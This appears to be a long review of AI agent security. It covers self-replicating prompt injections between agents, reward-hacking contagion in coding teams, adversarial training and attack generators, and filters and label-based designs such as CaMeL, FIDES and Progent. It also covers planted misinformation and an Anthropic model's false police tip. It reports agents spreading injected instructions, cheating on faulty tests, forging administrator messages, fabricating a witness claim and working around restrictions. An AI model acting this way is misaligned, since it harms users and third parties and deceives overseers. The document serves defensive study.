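Later that month, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another demonstration against a deployed product. Researchers warned that a single phishing link could make OpenAI's tool for building agents produce malicious ones.

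### Prompts that copy themselves

An injection can also tell an agent to send the same text to other agents. An early experiment, Morris II, showed that such a self-copying prompt could spread between AI email assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recounts a later experiment, Prompt Infection, in which the prompt spread through messages sent directly from one agent to another. In both experiments, the models spread the attack without planning it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) instead describes a program that uses an agent to break into computers and install copies of itself.

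Zhang and colleagues tested self-copying prompts on OpenClaw, a widely used agent. In 63% of 2,250 trials, the agent saved the instructions, ran them and passed them on. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, with follow-up messages if the target hesitated. In all 90 further trials, the instructions remained in the configuration file after five restarts.

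Blocking the harmful command doesn't necessarily stop the attack from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues blocked such commands, the agents still saved the instructions and passed them on. Running the agents' tools in a sealed environment that discards changes to files did stop the spread. None of the 50 real OpenClaw configurations the team found online used this protection.

### When an outbreak grows

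Suppose each infected agent messages 20 others and 3% of them comply. Each infected agent then infects 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 others on average. Ten infected agents produce about six new infections, those six produce about four, and the outbreak dies out. If 8% comply, the average is 1.6, so ten infected agents produce 16 new infections, then about 26, then about 41. The tenth round alone would produce about 1,100.

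The tipping point is 5%, or one in 20. In general, if a share *p* of contacts comply, an outbreak tends to grow when each infected agent reaches more than 1/*p* others. An outbreak that starts with one agent and averages 1.6 infections per carrier will still die out about a third of the time, because the first few carriers may by chance convince nobody.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar model to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others. If their owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents in each round, about 95% would remain infected. If the owners cleaned up half, between 37% and 58% would.

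Such projections warrant caution because these models leave out a lot. My simple version above assumes that every message reaches an agent that isn't yet infected, that nobody cleans up infected agents, and that every agent is equally likely to comply. Real agents repeatedly message the same few contacts, so an outbreak can run out of new targets long before it reaches the whole population.

Whether an outbreak spreads also depends on which models the agents run. If half the agents in the example ran a model that never complied, the average would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found differences that large. They used a language model to evolve self-spreading messages over many generations, keeping the ones that spread best. They then passed these messages along chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their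 conversation history after each meeting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed the messages on, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The message can also change as agents pass it on. In the chains, one about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on a type of computer system. The most successful messages included an instruction to copy them word for word. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in direct messages, which lasted an average of three hops out of a possible five because each agent reworded them. Malicious skills, which agents pass on unchanged, lasted an average of 4.8 hops.

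The same breeding method failed when Papadopoulos and colleagues moved their experiment to a simulated social network, a busier setting where the agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. The team also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts but no evidence that any spread very successfully.

The two studies found different effects from warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the message. In the OpenClaw tests, the strongest written warning reduced the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that once the hostile instructions were in the configuration file, the model gave them the same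 authority as the warning beside them.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other without being told to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, recording the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test. It could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

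When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

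Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other differences between the groups could explain part of that gap. But in a separate experiment that controlled what agents saw, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

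An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

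Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

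## Hardening the model and restricting what the agent can do

Suppose a stranger's email with hidden instructions reaches the business owner's assistant. A developer can try to make the model less likely to obey them, or restrict what the assistant can do so that obeying them does little harm.

For databases, fixing the command in advance worked better than trying to recognise malicious input. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that the same fix can't work inside a model because ordinary language lacks the necessary grammar, so developers must use controls outside the model to separate commands from input. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools for this purpose, but most of the evidence on adaptive attacks also supports their argument.

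### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, developers search for attacks that work on a model and then train the model on them, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker wants. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an assistant that refuses to read a suspicious inbox can't pay the invoices in it. It has to ignore the injected text and still use the rest of the email.

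Human testers can't write enough attacks to train a model on, and a model that trains on a small set learns to resist only those. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to write the attacks instead. In each round, GPT-Red receives a harmful goal and one place to write, such as a single search result that the defending model will read. It tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

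OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. In scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time on average, and none of the contest's human attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them. In a separate test with attacks in chat messages, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%.

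These results are less conclusive than they look. The attacker in the first test was the same model that had supplied the training attacks, and the replayed human attacks were fixed, a type that recent models already handle well. OpenAI also kept some of the strongest attacks, several datasets and all agentic coding out of training. On these, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

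GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it forged details that made its message appear to come from an administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

### Why a larger set of attacks can train a weaker defence

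An attack generator that often breaks a model doesn't necessarily produce good training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith broke the model on 69% of 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke it on 33% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. They reported the worst result of the three. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 47.5% of scenarios (19 of 40), compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for the other copy.

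This is probably because the generated attacks repeat the same method. Rewarding an attack generator for every success does little to push it toward a second method once it has found one that works. Both generators are also rewarded for variety, but that reward depends on wording, so rephrasing the same attack can earn it. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, may learn to resist only that trick. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained an attacker against a single defender, and it got more varied attacks by using several defenders.

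The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The comparison by He and colleagues covered four settings, with two models and two training methods. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three settings, sometimes by a small margin, and the slightly stronger one in the fourth. Simple attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B in all 40 scenarios, so the 47.5% figure does not estimate how often attackers would succeed in general. A language model judged how varied the attacks were, and nobody had checked its judgements against human ones.

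He and colleagues' method, PIPETTE, keeps a list of known strategies and gives the attack generator a higher reward for a success that none of them accounts for. It produced the largest set of the three, with 8,299 attacks, and the lowest worst-case rate, 20% with the same training method. A large set therefore doesn't hurt if it is varied enough.

Adversarial training can also make a model less useful. In one setting, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to 15%. A single reward for the whole task doesn't tell the model which of its words caused a failure, so it may learn to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. PIPETTE adds a score for each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word):

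log [ P(word | told to ignore the injection) / P(word | told to obey it) ]

The score is positive if telling the model to ignore the injected text makes the word more likely, and training then reinforces that word. With this addition, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

On the same scenarios, the full method reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. But the attacker was a small model with about 250 tries per scenario. The Google DeepMind tests with sixteen attacking agents showed that a defence can do much worse against a stronger attacker.

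### Filters

An input filter screens each tool result before the agent reads it. Adaptive attackers got past most such filters in 2025, and a filter that does block attacks can also reduce the number of user tasks the agent completes. He et al. tested a filter called PromptGuard on Qwen3-4B with fixed attacks. It cut the average share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 33% to 10%, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 44% to 26%.

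The loss arises because PromptGuard discards the whole tool result if any part looks hostile. An attacker could therefore stop an assistant from using a web page it needs by adding a hostile line to the page. PromptArmor, described in *ToolFence* (2026), tries to remove only the hostile part. It uses a language model to find that part, and an attacker can try to inject instructions into this model too. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns of this weakness in filters built on language models.

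Training and filters make a given attack less likely to work, but neither limits the damage when one succeeds. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Sandboxes, approval prompts and labels

Least privilege limits the damage directly. If the owner asks only for a summary of the inbox, the software can withhold the payment tool so that no email can cause a payment.

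A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. It suits a code-testing agent, which needs little outside access. It offers less protection for an email assistant, which has to send messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

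An approval prompt asks the user to approve a risky action before the agent takes it. This works if the user reads the prompt and can tell a good request from a bad one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that frequent prompts tire users and give attackers a chance to deceive them.

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules on where it may go. A sandbox can permit or forbid email, but labels allow narrower rules, such as letting the assistant send an invoice only to the accountant.

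### The email assistant under CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, combines labels with a strict division of work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts, which would handle the owner's invoices roughly as follows.

The owner asks the assistant to pay the invoices due this week and report back. A planning model receives this request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that searches the inbox for invoices, extracts the supplier, amount, account number and due date from each, pays those due this week and lists the payments. The program is then fixed, so no email can add a step to it.

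Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. When the program needs details from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only fill in the requested fields. Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The instruction may affect what the second model writes in those fields, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no forwarding step.

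The second model can still return a false value, such as the stranger's account number in place of the supplier's. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and the label stays on the value as the program passes it along. In an email example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a recipient's address that the second model extracted from untrusted text still counts as untrusted when the program tries to send the message.

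Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The owner's policy might allow payments only to account numbers from a saved list of suppliers. The program can pay the three routine invoices by looking up each supplier on that list. The fourth invoice gives a new account number, which came from an email, so the payment fails the check even if the supplier really has changed banks. The owner then has to ring the supplier and decide whether to allow the payment.

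Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the program before it runs. One of their rules reads:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point of every possible run", and a value is tainted if it depends on untrusted data. The program must therefore never send money to a recipient, or in an amount, that comes from untrusted data. The check rejects a plan that breaks this rule before the agent spends time or money running it, and the planning model can then try to repair the plan. The check has to cover every path the program might take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

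The protection doesn't depend on the second model's good judgement. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, for one example plan with labels, no forbidden message is sent, whatever that model answers. The proof covers only that plan, and the paper also shows where labels can fail. Suppose a program sends a supplier a firm reply if a private note mentions a dispute, and a friendly one otherwise. Neither reply contains any text from the note, so labels that follow only the data would allow both, but the supplier could infer from the tone whether the note mentions a dispute.

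CaMeL's protections make an agent somewhat less useful and require much more computing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed about 2.8 times as much text. Small models struggle to write the programs at all. *CapLite* (2026) describes a case in which CaMeL, running on Qwen3-1.7B, called the model 30 times without using any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and programming.

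### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes, so it can react to what it finds. It stores untrusted tool results where the planner can't read them and gives the planner only a name for each. For example, the planner can tell the software to send "email 3" to someone without reading it.

In FIDES, every piece of data has one label for trust and another for its permitted readers. A combination of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both parts may read the result. If the owner and the accountant may read one document, and the owner and a supplier may read another, only the owner may read a summary of both. FIDES checks these labels before each action. Typical rules allow a payment only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to make it, and allow a message only if every recipient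 may read its contents.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email says. The planner can then send a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone has requested a meeting, to a separate model without tools. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit new instructions into a yes or no, so a policy may let the answer influence the next action. Costa and colleagues didn't include this restriction on answers in their benchmark tests.

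None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against FIDES when its rules were on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent, so hiding the data wasn't enough on its own. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, all with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Application | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
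|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

An ordinary agent completes fewer tasks under the rules. FIDES recovers part of that loss, except in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The banking losses are harder to fix with a better model, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

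### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, which blocks any call not allowed by a list of rules on which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A developer can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL would require rebuilding it. But Progent doesn't track where data came from, so if an account number satisfies the rule, the payment goes through no matter who supplied the number.

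A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before seeing any outside text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow the agent only to find that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the rules can restrict its messages to that recipient.

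Progent adopts new rules automatically only if they allow no tool calls that the current rules forbid. Any other change needs approval. A logic program checks whether the new rules allow anything more, so a fooled language model can't add permissions without approval.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and the simulated user approved all of them. The guarantee about unapproved changes therefore gave no protection in these tests, so the low rate must have come largely from the language model's rules. The first rules alone, with no later changes, cut the rate to 2.5%.

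### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested that weak point in June 2026. They noted that the field had mostly judged systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent by fixed attacks, which had also made the twelve broken defences look strong. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to get the model that writes Progent's rules to permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to write the rules and to run the agent.

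The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of scenarios on average over three runs. That average rises to about 4% without a set of office tasks in which no attack worked, even on the undefended agent. A fixed attack succeeded in 4.2% of scenarios with Progent and 25.8% without it.

Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, perhaps because text polite enough to pass as routine was also less likely to make the agent act. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand. They didn't use the kind of automated search that broke the earlier defences, or try to reach the attacker's goal using only permitted actions. The low rate could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Shi and colleagues had found similar rates, from about 0.5% to 4.2%, with their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

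Under the fixed attack, Progent lowered the share of Slack tasks completed from 47.5% to 20.8%, but did not lower it for banking tasks. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and reconsider them after tool calls. A stronger model might write better rules, so that fewer tasks would fail, but each call would be more expensive.

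### Where restrictions fail

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in data, such as Alice's to-do list or a customer's email asking the owner to change an order. These instructions are legitimate, but they reach the agent by the same route as an attack. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but in only 5% of office tasks. Rules strict enough to stop attacks also block many such tasks, so the usual compromise is to ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues regard these tasks as the deepest open problem for defences of this kind, because nobody has worked out which of them an agent can do safely.

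Restrictions also depend on someone writing the right policy. If the owner allows payments to anyone who has emailed an invoice before, an attacker could send a harmless invoice in May and a fraudulent one in June, and every check would work as designed and still allow the payment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written Progent policies as error-prone and adds that hostile tool results may lead the model that updates the policies to loosen them. Labels can be wrong too. In one deployed form of FIDES, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the software treats it as the user's own words.

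Even a correct policy permits some harm. An injected review could lead a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user would accept. Progent can't prevent this, because its rules allow the agent to buy any of them. Checks on actions also don't protect the content of a summary. CaMeL could stop a hostile email from triggering a payment, but the email could still cause the agent to leave an urgent deadline out of its report to the owner.

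Approval prompts leave the hardest cases to users who are unlikely to study them. Experienced Claude Code users skip manual approval more often than beginners do. A business owner who has approved fifty genuine payments will probably approve the fifty-first without checking the account number. Progent's 6% suggests that software can keep prompts rare, at least on a benchmark. A useful prompt would also show what is unusual, for example that the account number is new and came from an email.

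### What industry guidance recommends

Developers and standards bodies no longer promise a complete fix. OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues), and OWASP ranks it as the most serious risk for LLM applications. OWASP's 2025 guidance recommends combining several defences: giving the model only the access it needs, marking outside content as untrusted, filtering inputs and outputs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and regularly testing the system with simulated attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* likewise recommends adding CaMeL's checks to sandboxes and other defences, especially for companies that can't retrain the models they use.

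For the business owner, this could mean a hardened model that can read emails but not delete them, and can pay only saved accounts, up to a weekly limit. The assistant would ask for approval only when an account number is new. The owner would spend a few minutes a month on phone calls, and an attacker would have to deceive both the owner and the model.

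## How agents take in, repeat and act on false information

Hardened models and restricted tools protect an agent from instructions given by untrusted sources. They protect it much less from false information from those sources, which can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything.

Suppose the business owner asks the assistant whether to renew a contract with a packaging supplier. A rival of the supplier has put a fake local news story online saying that the supplier is about to close. The assistant finds the story and saves a note about the closure. It then tells the owner, and perhaps a finance agent, that the supplier is closing, and one of them cancels the contract. The false claim has passed through four stages: someone planted it, the assistant retrieved and stored it, the assistant repeated it, and someone acted on it. The rival never interacted directly with the assistant.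 The same false claim could also have arisen without a rival if the model had confused two companies with similar names.

### Why separating instructions from data doesn't help

A database that treats whatever a customer types as a name can't verify that the name is real. Similarly, a model that ignored every command in web pages would still take in the news of the closure, because the owner asked for that kind of information. A filter for injected commands wouldn't catch the news either, because it contains no commands.

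Labels help more, but mainly at the last stage, when the agent acts. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, would mark the claim that the supplier is closing as untrusted, and a policy could stop an untrusted claim from triggering a cancellation. But the owner wanted a report, and nearly everything in a report about the outside world comes from untrusted pages. A rule that kept out the false article would also keep out the true ones, since both carry the same label. FIDES has a similar limit. Even if its planner learns only a yes or no from an untrusted page, the rival succeeds if the answer to "Is the supplier closing?" is a wrong "yes".

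### Planted claims and data voids

The best-known source of planted claims is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which the news site Decode39 describes as nearly 300 websites posing as legitimate news outlets. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that chatbots and Wikipedia increasingly cite the network. A Wikipedia citation can make the network's claims look more credible to the next agent that finds them.

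Some researchers suspect "LLM grooming", in which propagandists publish material so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. The Soufan Center cites researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern who instead blame data voids, which are topics with little credible information online. Blocking the network's sites would help against grooming, but if data voids are the cause, an agent would probably pick up another dubious source.

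A fake video in the 2026 US midterm campaign showed how quickly a claim can fill such a void. The video, probably AI-generated, appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, falsely accused him of misconduct. The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real former student had said he was not the man in the video.

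In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, describes what happened next. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a history of posting fake whistleblower videos. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that almost 24 hours after it appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, though the pages it cited didn't mention the matter.

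The question was hard to answer because somebody had already posted an accusation. A useful answer would have traced it to a single unconfirmed video. Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". That is plausible, but the 850,000 people watched the video itself. It is unclear how many others encountered the claim through an AI tool, and whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or just benefited from them.

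### How often AI search tools repeat planted claims

Chatbots had done better in a test three months earlier. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with access to the web.

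The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time on average, or in roughly 135 of 180 answers. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with four conventional search engines. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims they covered, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. The comparison favored the search engines, because a page of links passed if at least one relevant link didn't simply repeat the falsehood, even though a reader might have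 clicked on another.

Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first point is fair, since a test made up entirely of propaganda is a poor measure of the error rate on ordinary questions. The second is weaker. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, for example, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and only in the sixth paragraph added that it could find no official confirmation. A person might read that far, but a short summary passed to another agent could easily omit the warning.

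The age of the claims may help explain why the July results differ from the Talarico case. Some of the narratives in the July test dated back to December 2025, so journalists had had time to answer them, while the Talarico video was a day old. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An average over older claims may therefore be a poor guide to how these tools handle a new claim on its first day, when an agent that monitors the news is most likely to encounter it.

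The sources an agent retrieves also seem to matter. State-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled the model, or they may be more common on topics with little good coverage. Across all the tools, AI answers cited state-linked sites about as often as ordinary search results did. In the same month, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported on chatbots that drew on an outlet under European Union sanctions.

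A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and they found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A state can influence answers this way without planting a particular claim, because it has shaped most of the available text.

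### Invented claims and notes that outlive a correction

Agents also make claims that their cited sources don't support. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, also cited by NPR, found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages. An unsupported claim may well be true, but a reader can't easily check it. If each claim had an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with ten claims would have about a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − (8/9)¹⁰).

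If an agent saves an invented claim to memory, the note may look the same as one taken from a reliable document. Suppose an agent guesses that a packaging supplier needs 60 days' notice and saves the figure. A month later it retrieves the note, treats the guess as a fact and puts it in a letter. The letter then goes into the owner's files, and when a later search finds it, it looks like a second source for the figure.

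Corrections don't automatically update an agent's saved notes. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them, and Google also updated some of its responses. But if a research agent had saved the Talarico accusation on the morning of October 21, X's suspension of the account and the published fact check would not have changed the agent's memory. The agent would have to search again, and it has little reason to do so if it already has an answer saved. Saving the source and date with each claim would at least show the agent or its user which notes need rechecking.

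### When several agents agree

A common way to catch errors is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

The gain from majority voting depends on the agents making different mistakes. If all three agents rely on one poisoned page, they vote unanimously for the wrong answer. If shared pages caused all of their errors, the majority would be right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

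Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of its errors come from false pages that all three read, so all three are wrong together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each agent is right about 94.7% of the time and the majority about 99.2%, which makes the majority right on about 94.2% of all questions. Adding more agents that read the same pages could never raise that figure above 95%.

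Shared errors also make unanimous answers less reliable. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases when the agents' errors are independent, but about once in 17 when half the errors are shared. An owner who has learned to trust the assistant when the finance agent agrees with it could be misled by false information on a page that both agents read.

The same problem arises when one agent counts sources. Decode39 describes an audit in which NewsGuard asked Claude about a false claim that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven sites in the Pravda network had amplified the claim. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the claim is true, and that an independent report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Eleven independent reports would multiply the odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048, and make the claim about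 95% likely. Eleven copies of one report should only double the odds, which leaves the claim about 2% likely. The agent therefore has to count independent origins, not sites, which is difficult when the sites hide their connection. It can also check the claim against other figures. In March 2026, Ukrainian officials said that 70 people had died illegally crossing any of the country's borders since February 2022.

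Agents that share their work can lose their independence even if they begin with different sources. In Vaid's programming experiments, agents often copied cheats they saw in the team's shared record. The result suggests that an agent asked to check another agent's answer should work out its own first, although cheating on a test is not the same as believing a false claim.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

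An agent's errors matter more when it can send what it writes to someone who may rely on it. On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, one of which is Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

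An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, although nobody had planted anything to prompt it. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages had a tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the site gave no description of the perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

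Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but a detective who received the tip couldn't have known it. Anthropic describes most of the incidents in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the tip poorly, since no restriction prevented the model from submitting the form.

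The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police found it marked as spam in the website's records, and that it was never forwarded for investigation. The police didn't explain why it was marked as spam, so it's hard to say whether a better-written tip would have got through.

Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days after the submission. The police say the company told them on October 7, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's report gives October 8. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. The incident was probably harder to detect because the run would have looked like a success in a log, since Anthropic had asked for example tasks and the model had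 performed one.

### Which defences help

Better sources seem to help most with planted claims. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, but that takes too long to help with a day-old claim. Web search is faster and can find sources that most readers wouldn't. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. An AI tool found the debunking and summarised it for him.

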